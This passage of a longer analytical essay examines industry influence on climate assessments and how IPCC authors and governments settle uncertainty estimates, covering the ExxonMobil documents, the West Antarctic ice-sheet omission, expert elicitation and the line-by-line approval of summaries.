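Hoffert remembers the earlier work as a collaboration with "no divisions, no agendas". This fits the advocacy coalition framework's idea that people learn more from each other when conflict is moderate. In the early 1980s no government was about to limit fossil fuels, and Exxon hoped that good research would earn it a say in later decisions. By 1990 governments were preparing a treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader*, which draws on company documents and former employees, attributes the shift in Exxon's public line to its fear that public agreement about the science would lead to expensive policies.

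Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, examined the gap between private and public statements more systematically. They compared the positions taken in 187 documents, including internal papers, scientific articles and newspaper advertisements, on whether climate change was real, human-caused, serious and solvable. They concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public. The company rejects such accounts as misleading. It says it took the risks seriously and did decades of research with others, but having done that research makes its advertisements harder to excuse.

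The two companies show that what experts learn may have little effect on their organisation. Members paid dues to the Global Climate Coalition to prevent mandatory limits, and an accurate account of the contrarian theories would not have helped them do that. The committee could delete Bernstein's five pages without consequence because nobody outside would know. Newspaper readers first heard about the pages in 2009, after carmakers sued over state emission rules and had to hand over documents.

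An assessment body could make it harder for companies to deny in public what their experts accept in private. It could ask industry experts for their own estimates, separately from their employers' positions, and keep a dated record of the answers. Some experts would refuse or repeat their employer's position, but others might be glad to be asked. Bernstein stayed involved with the IPCC after leaving Mobil and became a coordinating lead author of the chapter on industry in the fourth assessment.

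### Companies that changed position

Some companies did change what they said in public. BP left the coalition in October 1996. In May 1997 it became the first big oil company to call for precautionary action on climate change, in a speech by its chief executive, John Browne, at Stanford University. Browne said the time to consider policy on the link between greenhouse gases and climate change was "when the possibility cannot be discounted and is taken seriously by the society" to which BP belonged, not when science had conclusively proved the link.

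Browne mainly argued for a lower standard of proof, and one of his two reasons was what other people thought. He did not claim that BP had raised its estimate of the risk, and the change in BP's policy position need not have involved any new belief about the climate.

BP also had commercial reasons to change its position. It sold natural gas, which produces less carbon dioxide than coal, and had a solar business. It was based in Europe, where governments were more likely than the US Congress to limit emissions. By supporting limits, BP could hope to influence their details.

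Exxon and BP had access to much the same information, so exposure to the evidence cannot explain why they acted differently. In the autumn of 1996, BP's head environmental adviser, Klaus Kohlhase, organised a symposium in Paris with Flannery and another Exxon manager, where economists debated what a climate treaty would cost in front of officials, lobbyists and IPCC experts. BP left the coalition at about that time, while Exxon stayed and fought the treaty.

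Eight more companies had left by 2000, including Ford in 1999. Ford later wrote that it had questioned the science in the early 1990s but then "started listening", and gave the scientific consensus as its reason. The coalition blamed "misinformation by fringe environmental groups" for Ford's departure. Both accounts are self-serving, and companies also faced other pressure. Shareholders had proposed resolutions, the campaign group Ozone Action was targeting members, and, according to Grist, activists protested at Shell's annual meeting in May 1997 about its membership.

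By the end of 1997, a company could also leave the coalition and gain some goodwill without facing a greater risk of regulation. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for developed countries, that December, but the US Senate had already made clear that it would not ratify such a treaty. A coalition official told Brulle that many American firms then "turned their attention elsewhere".

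A company's private planning would be better evidence of learning than a resignation. Managers who had changed their minds about warming should have changed the carbon price or sea level they assumed when deciding on new projects. BP's public policy has since moved in both directions. In 2025 the company cut its planned spending on renewable energy and raised its spending on oil and gas, presumably without any new doubts about the science.

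### Exxon as author and lobbyist

Industry has also supplied IPCC authors. W. David Montgomery, an American economist, was a lead author for the second assessment. He had led a 1991 study for the American Petroleum Institute that predicted severe economic damage from a carbon tax. Before the Kyoto talks, Montgomery testified to Congress about the costs of a treaty, using a model built with Paul Bernstein and another economist. (This Bernstein has no connection with the primer.) Paul Bernstein said in 2022 that it bothered him that their analysis "just talked about the costs". Montgomery brought the IPCC expertise on energy costs, but Drilled reports that he regularly mentioned his IPCC authorship when testifying against climate policies.

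Exxon's Flannery was a lead author of the third assessment, published in 2001. That February, less than three weeks after George W. Bush took office, Randol (2001), a lobbyist for what was now ExxonMobil, faxed the White House a memo about the IPCC. According to Climate Files' *2001 ExxonMobil's Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*, Randol asked whether the United States could have the IPCC's chair, Robert Watson, replaced, and whether the White House had removed several officials from "their positions of influence". He also wanted the proceedings delayed. Hasemyer and Cushman report that he suggested Christy take the scientific lead for the United States and Lindzen review its submissions.

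In April 2002 the Bush administration decided not to renominate Watson, and governments elected Rajendra Pachauri instead. NRDC's *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* credits the company with the result. The announcement came straight after private talks with oil, utility and car lobbyists, but the memo proves only that ExxonMobil asked for Watson to be replaced. The administration had its own reasons for disliking Watson's message, and many developing countries were glad to elect a chair from India.

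One of the officials named in the memo was Michael MacCracken. The company tried to have him removed even though he had worked with Exxon's scientists for years in the 1980s and had edited the report with Flannery's projection. MacCracken (2002) wrote to the company's board that it was "on the wrong side of history".

Flannery's IPCC work did not commit ExxonMobil to the panel's findings either. In a March 2002 letter to the White House, he described that work as part of his expertise, according to Climate Files' *2002 ExxonMobil Lobbyist Randy Randol Memorandum to White House*. He attached a position paper that accused the IPCC of an "all-too-apparent bias" towards playing down uncertainty. But his authorship made the contradiction easier to point out. In 2006 the Royal Society, Britain's national science academy, complained about ExxonMobil's misleading statements on the third assessment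 and reminded the company that one of its scientists had contributed to that assessment.

Later appointments also caused protests. In 2017 the IPCC chose an ExxonMobil employee and a Saudi Aramco employee to help write its special report on 1.5°C of warming. ETC Group (2017) says that 108 organisations asked the IPCC to reconsider, arguing that the choice broke its conflict-of-interest policy. Global Policy Forum's *Civil Society Letter to the IPCC Chair* (2017) says that the US government had proposed the ExxonMobil employee. Both men stayed on as authors. They were two among some 90, and their presence did not prevent a conclusion unwelcome to the oil industry: the report found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require bringing net carbon dioxide emissions to zero around 2050. It is harder to say whether they softened particular passages.

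Mathiesen (2025) reports in *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report* that the IPCC appointed Mustafa Babiker, an economist who has worked for Saudi Aramco for almost two decades, as a coordinating lead author for its seventh assessment. He is in joint charge of a chapter, a stronger position than Flannery had.

Babiker's employer is publicly known. The IPCC policy on conflicts of interest applies to the Bureau, coordinating lead authors, lead authors, review editors and the professional staff who support the working groups, but it does not list expert reviewers, observers or government delegates. The omission matters because industry representatives have not always made their connections clear. The Climate Investigations Center counted 45 people with ties to the Global Climate Coalition at the UN climate conference of July 1996, 17 of whom wore the badges of other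 organisations. Requiring everyone who comments on a draft to declare an employer and major funders would be easy and would exclude nobody.

### Why industry behaved differently over ozone

The assessments of the ozone layer made much better use of industry experts. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans and to clean electronics. It also required governments to review the limits regularly with advice from expert panels. The technology panel had separate committees for the main uses of CFCs, and many committee members were engineers from companies that used them.

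These engineers were mostly asked whether a substitute worked. Electronics companies, for example, used a CFC to clean circuit boards. To test a water-based cleaner as a replacement, an engineer could wash a board with it and measure the residue left, and an engineer from a rival firm could repeat the test. In 1989 the technology panel judged that producers could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. The following year governments agreed to phase them out completely by that date.

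DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had already reversed its position. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in emissions. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA and led by Robert Watson, who later chaired the IPCC, reported that ozone had already declined over the northern mid-latitudes, where most Americans and Europeans live. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

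DuPont's reversal is stronger evidence of learning than BP's change. DuPont's markets and the law did not change between 4 and 24 March, and the main new development was the panel's finding. The company had also promised in the 1970s to stop production if reliable evidence showed that CFCs were harmful, so it had stated in advance what would change its position. The technical panels played no part in the reversal, since they started work the year after.

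DuPont had little to lose by accepting the science on CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue and whose future the Montreal Protocol had already limited. It was developing substitutes that it could sell for more, and a phase-out would create the market for them. Exxon had nothing comparable to sell in place of oil, which was most of its business. BP had partial substitutes in gas and solar, which may help explain why it changed its public position before Exxon did.

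The ozone committees also had easier questions to answer. A test can show within weeks whether a cleaner works, but nobody can check a forecast of warming in 2100 for decades, which makes it much easier for an unwilling company to cast doubt on it. Climate assessments do include some narrow technical questions, such as how well equipment captures carbon dioxide from a cement works. Company engineers know things about these questions that few outsiders do, as AI companies do about their own systems. But companies have an interest in exaggerating the cost of a change they oppose, so someone has to be able to check their answers.

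On the ozone panels, other companies could do much of that checking. Firms that made electronics or refrigerators had no particular loyalty to CFC producers. They faced a legal limit on a chemical they needed, so they wanted to know which substitutes worked, and engineers who served on the committees took that knowledge back to their firms. In the Global Climate Coalition, by contrast, fossil fuel companies were allied with the utilities, railways and carmakers that depended on their products. No law yet limited these companies' emissions, and they all expected to gain by delaying one.

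## Reaching agreement among authors: the effect on accuracy

Unlike the engineers on the ozone panels, IPCC authors can rarely settle a disagreement with a test, so they have to agree on a range through discussion. This can correct a colleague's mistake, but it can also lead them to leave out whatever they can't agree on, including the most serious risks.

### How author teams settle on a range

A chapter team starts from published estimates and decides how far to trust them. For future warming, most estimates come from a few dozen climate models. In the fifth assessment, Working Group I's authors rated the range covering the middle 90% of the models' results for the end of the century as only "likely", a term that allows up to a one-in-three chance of being wrong. They reasoned that the models might share a fault, in which case the spread among them would understate the real uncertainty.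 They had no formula for the size of this adjustment, so they had to agree on it.

The IPCC's calibrated language has two scales. *Confidence* runs from very low to very high in five steps, and depends on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. *Likelihood* expresses a probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
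| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of the IPCC's likelihood bands overlap. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", so authors who cannot agree on the stronger term can use the weaker one without anyone signing something they think is false.

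The IPCC took more than twenty years to standardise these terms for uncertainty. Jessica O'Reilly recounts the history in Part IV of De Pryck and Hulme's book on the panel (2022). In 1990 only Working Group I used such terms. The third assessment had common guidance, but Working Group III did not adopt it, and for the fourth each group could choose among several approaches. All three groups have followed the same guidance since the fifth. This guidance lets authors derive a probability from statistics or from a formal survey of experts, but in practice they mostly rely on their collective judgement. The published term therefore does not show how far the authors' individual views differed.

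Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 of these terms in Working Group I's volume of the fifth assessment. In that volume's summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". They call this tone remarkably conservative. But a word count cannot show that IPCC authors were too cautious, because "likely" is too cautious only if the things it describes turn out to be true much more often than the term suggests. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues also point out that the IPCC reports many quantities as a "likely range" by convention, which raises the count.

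### How agreement can hide a small risk

Suppose a chapter has ten authors, and each privately writes down the probability of some disaster this century. Eight write 1% and two write 20%. The median is 1%. The average is 4.8%:

(8 × 1% + 2 × 20%) / 10 = 4.8%

If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion using the median and $480 billion using the average. Either figure could be the better one, because the two outliers may know more about the subject than the other eight or may have trusted one paper too much. A third common method, which averages the logarithms of the odds, gives a probability of about 1.9%, or an expected loss of about $190 billion. The choice of rule alone can change the answer almost fivefold, which is a good reason to choose it before anyone has seen the estimates.

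An IPCC team has to agree on a sentence, and the wording it chooses can obscure its members' estimates. The eight would accept "exceptionally unlikely", but the two would not. The narrowest term in the table that fits everyone's estimate is "unlikely", which covers anything from zero to a third. The authors could also write that the disaster "cannot be excluded", which all ten believe but which contains no number. Or they could report only a likely range, which needs to cover just 66% of the probability and so can leave out the disaster even if its chance is 20%. Each of these statements would be true, but a reader could not learn from any of them that two of the ten authors put the chance of disaster at one in five.

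Reaching agreement can also make an estimate more accurate. If the eight find a mistake in the two outliers' reasoning and persuade them, the team's answer improves, while a simple average of the original estimates would still include the mistake. The philosopher Boaz Miller, whose work Mike Hulme discusses in the same book, thinks a consensus is a sign of knowledge only if the people who agree share standards of evidence and have varied backgrounds, and if separate lines of evidence support the same conclusion. In the mid-2000s the evidence on West Antarctica supported different conclusions.

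### The West Antarctic ice sheet

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough vulnerable ice to raise the sea by about 3–6 metres if it disintegrated. That would take between a few centuries and a few thousand years. Much of the ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, so warm seawater can melt it from underneath. Floating ice shelves at the edge slow the flow of the ice behind them.

In its third assessment, in 2001, the IPCC judged the West Antarctic ice sheet stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain upper limit for its loss after that. It projected that the sea would rise by 0.09–0.88 metres between 1990 and 2100. Over the next few years, scientists observed parts of the sheet changing much faster than the models had simulated. On the Antarctic Peninsula, the Larsen B ice shelf broke up in 2002 and the glaciers behind it sped up. Some experts thought the changes might be temporary, but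 many others began to reconsider the future of the whole sheet.

The scientists who wrote the fourth assessment therefore had models they knew to be unreliable and no established replacement. *Climate change prediction*, a 2013 paper by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, describes four options. The scientists could use the old models with warnings attached, publish several rough estimates and discuss how credible each one was, or present their figures as a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth option, which was to calculate the parts they understood, such as the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers, and make no forecast of changes in ice flow.

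The result did include some ice flow. The IPCC (2007) estimated how much ice had been lost between 1993 and 2003 because the flow had recently sped up, and assumed that this loss would continue at the same rate. On that assumption, the sea would rise by 0.18–0.59 metres between the last two decades of the 20th century and the 2090s. The IPCC also calculated the effect of two alternatives. If the extra flow gradually died away, the rise would be 0.02 metres smaller. If it grew in proportion to global temperature, it would add 0.1–0.2 metres to the top of the range, taking it to almost 0.8. The IPCC wrote that it could not assess how likely these alternatives were, and put 0.18–0.59 in the main table.

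The authors disclosed the omission by noting in the table that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow" and warning in the text that larger values were possible. But many readers remembered the numbers and forgot the warning, according to *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012). A coastal planner comparing the two assessments could easily have concluded that the danger had shrunk, because the top of the range fell from 0.88 to 0.59 metres just as the news from Antarctica was getting worse. The IPCC had sound reasons for most of the reduction, mainly better estimates of how much heat the ocean absorbs, and the two ranges also covered slightly different periods.

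O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed the scientists involved and studied IPCC documents to find out why the estimate had disappeared. They conclude that the new data mattered most. The available rough estimates had not been peer reviewed, and some missed the deadline. The IPCC had also made the work harder by using new writing teams and changing the structure of the report.

Other authors in the same assessment handled similar uncertainty differently. For climate sensitivity, Working Group I published a wide spread of results with their probabilities. Working Group II acknowledged having no generally agreed basis for projecting West Antarctica, but still gave a range for what the two big ice sheets might add to sea level in the long term and stated its confidence in that range. So the IPCC's rules allowed authors to publish a number, and a different team might have done so. Hulme cites an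 experiment in which 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

None of the people O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. This counts against the simplest explanation, that worried scientists gave way to a cautious majority. It seems more likely that the IPCC authors thought a number needed broad expert support, saw that no number had it, and so didn't give one. Several later said this was the best judgement possible with the information they had.

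Curry (2012), a prominent critic of the IPCC, found no "shenanigans" in the case in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, but would have published the full range of plausible scenarios, including rough calculations. O'Reilly and colleagues, who think the IPCC underestimates danger, also suggest publishing the range as an alternative, an unusual point of agreement between the two sides.

The fifth assessment, in 2013, put changes in ice flow back into the range. It added that only the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push the rise well above that range this century. The sixth projected a rise by 2100 of 0.28–0.55 metres with very low emissions and 0.63–1.01 metres with very high emissions, according to *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report* from ICCI, a network that campaigns on the world's ice. The sixth assessment also stated that a rise approaching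 2 metres "cannot be ruled out" with very high emissions, as RealClimate quotes it. These figures are not strictly comparable with those of 2007, because the starting dates and emission scenarios differ, but the later reports support the warning in the 2007 text more than the number in its table.

### The case for "least drama"

Brysse and colleagues see the ice sheet as one example of a wider pattern. They argue that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Scientists value restraint and objectivity, and many distrust any claim that provokes strong feelings. The usual statistical threshold of 95% has a similar effect, because it protects much better against reporting a false finding than against missing a real one.

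Brysse and colleagues think scientists particularly fear raising false alarms. This is a stronger claim than saying that scientists fear being wrong, because if they feared every kind of error equally, they would overestimate about as often as they underestimated.

The best illustration is a NASA warning about the ozone layer. In February 1992 the agency said that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, because its aircraft had found very high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone. The late winter was then warmer than expected and no hole appeared that spring, though a severe one did open over the Arctic in 2011. After the 1992 warning, the *Washington Times* accused NASA of creating a panic for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman responded that the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know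 of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too calm.

They also interviewed ozone scientists who knew the IPCC. Jonathan Shanklin, a co-discoverer of the Antarctic ozone hole, thought that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than the published ones. Neil Harris, who had contributed to the second and third assessments, thought each report had given too little emphasis to extreme possibilities, and suggested that the attacks on Santer had made later authors more careful. Both men gave their impressions years afterwards, and neither had recorded his colleagues' estimates at the time.

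Brysse and colleagues argue that politics cannot fully explain why scientists resist dramatic findings, because they also do so where no industry is involved. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too spectacular. But the idea was also new, and scientists resist most new ideas. Separating the effect of drama from that of novelty requires a case in which the new evidence is milder than the accepted view, such as climate sensitivity. The reduction that delegates argued over in Stockholm followed studies that suggested a lower figure, and the next assessment raised the bottom of the likely range from 1.5°C to 2.5°C. Although this is only one case, it fits the hypothesis, because the authors accepted the milder evidence fairly quickly and it turned out to be too mild.

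### How the old projections did

The hypothesis predicts that outcomes will usually be worse than the IPCC expected. Brysse and colleagues rely on several earlier checks, starting with one by Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues in 2007. The third assessment had projected sea level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, while satellites measured 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Temperature had risen by 0.33°C in 16 years, which was in the upper part of the projected range. *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 review, found that the sea was rising about 80% faster than the IPCC had projected and that Arctic summer ice was shrinking much faster than in the models.

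These checks are less independent than they look. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the 2009 review used much of the same data, but they describe it as the work of a different group. In fact, Rahmstorf co-wrote it. In 2008, Roger Pielke Jr. got more mixed results. He found that the first assessment, from 1990, overestimated both warming and sea level, the next two underestimated sea level, and the later temperature projections were roughly right.

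The IPCC also left some things out altogether. Frozen ground in the far north holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, and some of it escapes as the ground thaws. None of the panel's projections up to 2007 included this release of carbon. Such an omission biases a projection in a known direction, even if nobody can yet measure by how much.

Some of the evidence looks weaker now than it did in 2013. Arctic summer sea ice reached a record low in 2012, shortly before the paper came out, and that record stood for more than a decade. Carbon dioxide emissions were close to the highest scenarios in the 2000s but have grown more slowly since.

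The IPCC's temperature projections show little sign of a consistent bias. The 1990 report projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade, but the actual rate has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than assumed. The phase-out of CFCs, which also trap heat, helped slow the increase. In a 2020 paper, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 model projections made between 1970 and 2007, including those in the first four IPCC assessments, with observed warming. Ten matched it, and 14 did when the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual build-up of greenhouse gases and other influences.

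Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf checked the IPCC's 1996 sea-level projection against thirty years of satellite data. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* summarises their 2025 paper. The IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9. But it had underestimated the contribution of the ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only about 1 centimetre too low, the IPCC must have overestimated something else by roughly a centimetre. The projection was accurate partly because these errors cancelled out, and they may not do so over the next thirty years if ice becomes a larger part of the total.

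Once the IPCC included ice flow, the underestimate seems to have disappeared. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, checked the fifth assessment's projections of sea-level rise for 2007–2022. The projected average was 4.0 millimetres a year, and the observed average was about 3.7. The two agreed within their uncertainties over 96% of the ocean area studied. The projections tended to overestimate the contribution from ice and water on land. However, the observed contributions add up to only about 2.5 millimetres a year, well short of the observed total, so the figures for the separate contributions deserve less trust. An earlier comparison, reported in The News International's *Earth’s ice sheets tracking worst-case climate scenarios*, found that the ice sheets were losing mass about as fast as in the most pessimistic projections.

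The evidence supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. The IPCC underestimated ice loss for years because its authors gave little or no weight to processes they could not model, but it has not consistently underestimated warming. None of these checks can yet test the high end of the range for 2100, where the hypothesis matters most.

### Errors in the other direction

The IPCC has also erred towards alarm. The chapter on Asia in Working Group II's 2007 volume gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues note that the date was about three centuries too early. It came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. The Japanese government asked in its comments on the draft how certain the claim was, but the chapter's authors did not address the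 question properly. The claim stayed in the chapter but did not get into the summary for policymakers.

This was a dramatic error, and a habit of caution did not prevent it. It also differed in kind from the error over West Antarctica. The ice sheet's specialists disagreed and said so, whereas hardly any glacier specialist would have accepted the Asia chapter's claim. Agreement among a chapter's authors is weak evidence of accuracy when none of them knows the subject well. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist writing for Working Group I, said afterwards that he had noticed the mistake in 2006 and warned colleagues.

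Some of the climate models prepared for the sixth assessment were too sensitive, the opposite problem from the ice models. Across the new models, a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually produced between 1.8°C and 5.6°C of warming. Other evidence, including past climates and the warming observed so far, made the highest figures hard to believe. The authors concluded that the true figure was very likely between 2°C and 5°C. They adjusted the models' projections of future warming to fit the other evidence, where earlier teams had mostly just averaged them, and this lowered the top of the range.

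The authors gave less weight to the most frightening results because they had independent evidence that the models behind them were wrong, though from outside the decision looks like another case of scientists avoiding drama. In the ice sheet case, the authors had no such evidence against a large rise in sea level, only a lack of models that could simulate it.

The same distinction weakens one of Brysse and colleagues' examples. They mention a 2005 experiment with thousands of simplified model runs, which implied a probability of nearly 5% that climate sensitivity is above 8°C. They suggest that the fourth assessment should have explored what this would mean. Later evidence has made a sensitivity that high look very improbable, so the IPCC authors who paid the result little attention in 2007 now seem to have been right, whatever their reasons.

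### Individuals, teams and governments

Caution can enter an IPCC assessment at three points, and each would need a different remedy. Individual scientists may understate a risk in the papers that the IPCC reviews. An author team may then leave out whatever its members cannot agree on. Finally, governments may weaken the summary when they approve it.

The authors decided on the 2007 omission in their own chapter, so governments did not cause it. Individual caution does not explain it well either. Soon after the report came out, several scientists published estimates of sea-level rise by 2100, some as high as 2 metres. Brysse and colleagues take this as a sign that caution may be stronger in groups than in individuals. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the scientists who published high estimates were not a random sample of the author team, and they had newer research.

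The levels also affect each other. O'Reilly suggests that authors now use calibrated terms more often partly because they expect delegates to question any sentence without one. If so, a team may drop a finding before any government objects to it, because the finding is hard to express in these terms, and nothing in the approval session would show why it was missing.

A good test would compare each author's private estimate with the range in the chapter, and the chapter with the approved summary. The second comparison is easy because both texts are public. The first would require collecting the estimates before the team's discussions begin, which would take each author perhaps an hour. Without those estimates, it is very hard to tell whether a team corrected its outliers or silenced them.

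### Asking experts separately

Structured expert judgement collects experts' estimates and then combines them by a rule. In the most common version, each expert answers two sets of questions. The researchers already know the answers to the first set, which might concern recent measurements from the same field. For every question, the experts give a central estimate and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth. An expert gets more weight if their ranges on the first set contain the truth about nine times in ten and are still narrow enough to be useful. The researchers then use these weights to combine the answers to the second set, which nobody can check yet.

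In a 2019 study, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used this method to ask 22 specialists how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level by 2100. With 2°C of warming, the combined median was 26 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 81. With 5°C, the median was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. When they included the other causes of sea-level rise, the chance of a total above 2 metres in the hotter case was more than 5%.

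This is far more useful for planning a flood barrier than a statement that larger values cannot be excluded. An engineer can compare the cost of building higher with a one-in-twenty chance that the extra height will be needed. Bamber and colleagues did not need the specialists to agree, so those with high estimates could affect the result without persuading anyone.

But the method has serious weaknesses. An expert who is good at estimating recent ice loss may be no better than anyone else at forecasting the collapse of an ice sheet, which nobody has ever measured. Experts also read the same papers, so their 22 answers are not independent evidence. Some of the highest estimates at the time reflected a theory that tall ice cliffs, once exposed to the sea, would collapse one after another. Researchers are still debating whether this could happen this century, according to Carbon Brief's *The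 challenges in projecting future global sea levels* (2026).

A later study illustrates how much high-end estimates of sea-level rise depend on the method. van de Wal (2022) writes that studies based on physical models mostly agree about the middle of the range, while the upper end remains contentious. His team estimated the upper end by asking what was physically plausible for each part of the rise, and arrived at 1.3–1.6 metres by 2100 under strong warming. Nobody can yet tell whether this figure is better than the sixth assessment's high-end scenarios, which, according to Utrecht University's *New high-end estimate of sea-level rise projections for 2100 and 2300*, used structured expert judgement and were around 30 centimetres higher.

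Others can at least criticise expert judgement, because the questions, answers and weights are written down. AI has even fewer past disasters against which to test an expert's accuracy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as a challenge for one of the main methods of modelling AI risk.

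### Storylines

The IPCC has responded to the problem by describing the extreme case without giving its probability. In its guidance for the fifth assessment, it encouraged authors to report on the tails of a distribution, because an improbable outcome can still matter a great deal. In the sixth assessment, it went further and used "low-likelihood, high-impact" storylines. A storyline describes a physically possible chain of events, such as the early break-up of ice shelves followed by the collapse of the cliffs behind them, and its consequences.

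A storyline solves the team's immediate problem because authors who put the chance at 1% and those who put it at 20% can both accept that the events are possible and describe the result in metres. In the assessment's main sea-level chart, a dashed line for very high emissions climbs well above the likely range.

But the dashed line is easy to misread. The notes to the IPCC's *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900* say that it marks the 83rd percentile of projections that include the poorly understood ice processes. About a sixth of the distribution therefore lies above the line, so it is not the worst case even within that set of projections, although Carbon Brief calls it a worst-case scenario. The authors also had low confidence in the whole set. "Low likelihood" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and city planners deciding how much to spend on sea defences would want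 to know which.

Scientists have continued to press for the extreme case to be reported. *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (Klein and Pearson, 2026) summarises an April 2026 paper in a Royal Society journal. The paper warns that ice-sheet models still miss some processes and that planning for at least 1 metre of rise this century may be necessary. It argues that the seventh assessment should keep such risks in its summary for policymakers. According to ICCI's *Sea-level Rise by 2100 Could Exceed IPCC Projections Under High Emissions Scenarios*, several past and present IPCC authors argued in 2020 that a rise above the likely range was far more probable than one below it, and that the panel's terms could hide this. A likely range drawn evenly around a central line makes the risks look balanced.

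### Publishing the minority's estimate

The simplest remedy would be to print the disagreement. Hulme says participants rarely use their right to have differing views recorded on a summary for policymakers, and reviews several arguments for using it more often. Requiring consensus can push experts into agreeing too early, and courts and parliaments keep their authority without unanimous decisions. Readers might also trust a majority view more if they could see that dissenters had a chance to state their views. Some scholars have even suggested that assessment authors should vote.

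A minority estimate could also do harm. Opponents of climate policy would quote the lowest figure and campaigners the highest, and newspapers might give two dissenting authors as much space as the other eight. A rule that let ice specialists publish a high estimate would also have let Christy or Lindzen publish a low one. The IPCC could not fairly have allowed only the first. Some authors might hold out for a separate estimate to get attention, when further discussion could have shown them that they were mistaken.

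An assessment body could reduce these problems by requiring a minority to give a probability, explain which evidence it weighed differently, and state what observation would change its mind. The majority could reply in the same place. The body could also collect everyone's estimates before and after the discussion and publish them without names, so that readers could see whether the outliers had moved and nobody would gain fame by refusing to. In the invented example, readers would then learn that eight authors put the risk at 1% and two at 20%, and why the two thought it was so high.

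## Approving the summary line by line: what governments change

After the authors agree on what to report, governments decide how much of it goes into the summary for policymakers. Delegates cannot change the research, but they can press the authors to drop a finding, qualify it or put another beside it. Their choices matter because few people read beyond the summary. According to Hughes, authors know that usually only reviewers, colleagues and students read a whole chapter.

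### How a session runs

A working group normally has about five days to approve a summary of some 30 pages. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, with observers and most authors at the back. The co-chairs, support staff and authors responsible for the section under discussion sit on a podium at the front. Staff project the draft onto a screen and highlight the current passage in yellow. The authors explain what they have revised and which part of the underlying report supports it. Delegates then ask questions and propose changes, while the chair presses them for exact wording.

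The scientists who wrote the underlying report judge whether each proposed change fits it, which limits what governments can ask for. Delegates cannot object to a finding just because it is inconvenient, so, according to De Pryck, they argue that a sentence is unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced, irrelevant to policy or too prescriptive, or that it breaks procedure. De Pryck thinks most comments make the summary clearer. But an observer often cannot tell whether a delegate who asks for "balance" wants a fairer sentence or a weaker one.

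Progress is slow at first. Anyone can have an opinion on a general introduction, so its three or four sentences can take half a day, and delegates are sometimes still on the first paragraphs at the end of the second day. When a difficult passage goes to a huddle or contact group, some delegates photograph the proposed wording and send it to their capitals, or phone a minister for instructions. If the group agrees on a text, it goes back to the plenary, where delegations that were not in the group can still object.

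### Tactics

Co-chairs have the most control before the session opens. They decide the order of the sections, who will chair each one and when delegates receive the final draft. Releasing the draft early gives governments time to build a detailed case against it, but if it is released late, the session may open with complaints about the lack of time. Experienced chairs told Hughes that they start slowly and show delegates they are listening, then rely on the goodwill this creates when the deadline approaches.

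Leaving the hard parts until late is risky. In 2007 the Working Group II session ran through the night into an extra day. One person chaired all of it, including a final stretch of more than 24 hours, and some participants called it one of the worst meetings they had attended. A lead author reportedly walked out after Chinese and Saudi objections lowered the stated certainty of a finding, though accounts differ.

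Delegates can also delay approval by objecting repeatedly, reopening passages the plenary has already approved, or staying away from a contact group and then rejecting its text because they were not there. A delegation that does this too often loses the goodwill it needs for its other requests. Delegates can also ask for more material. The 2022 mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it less usable. A simpler explanation is that many governments each wanted a sentence or two of their own.

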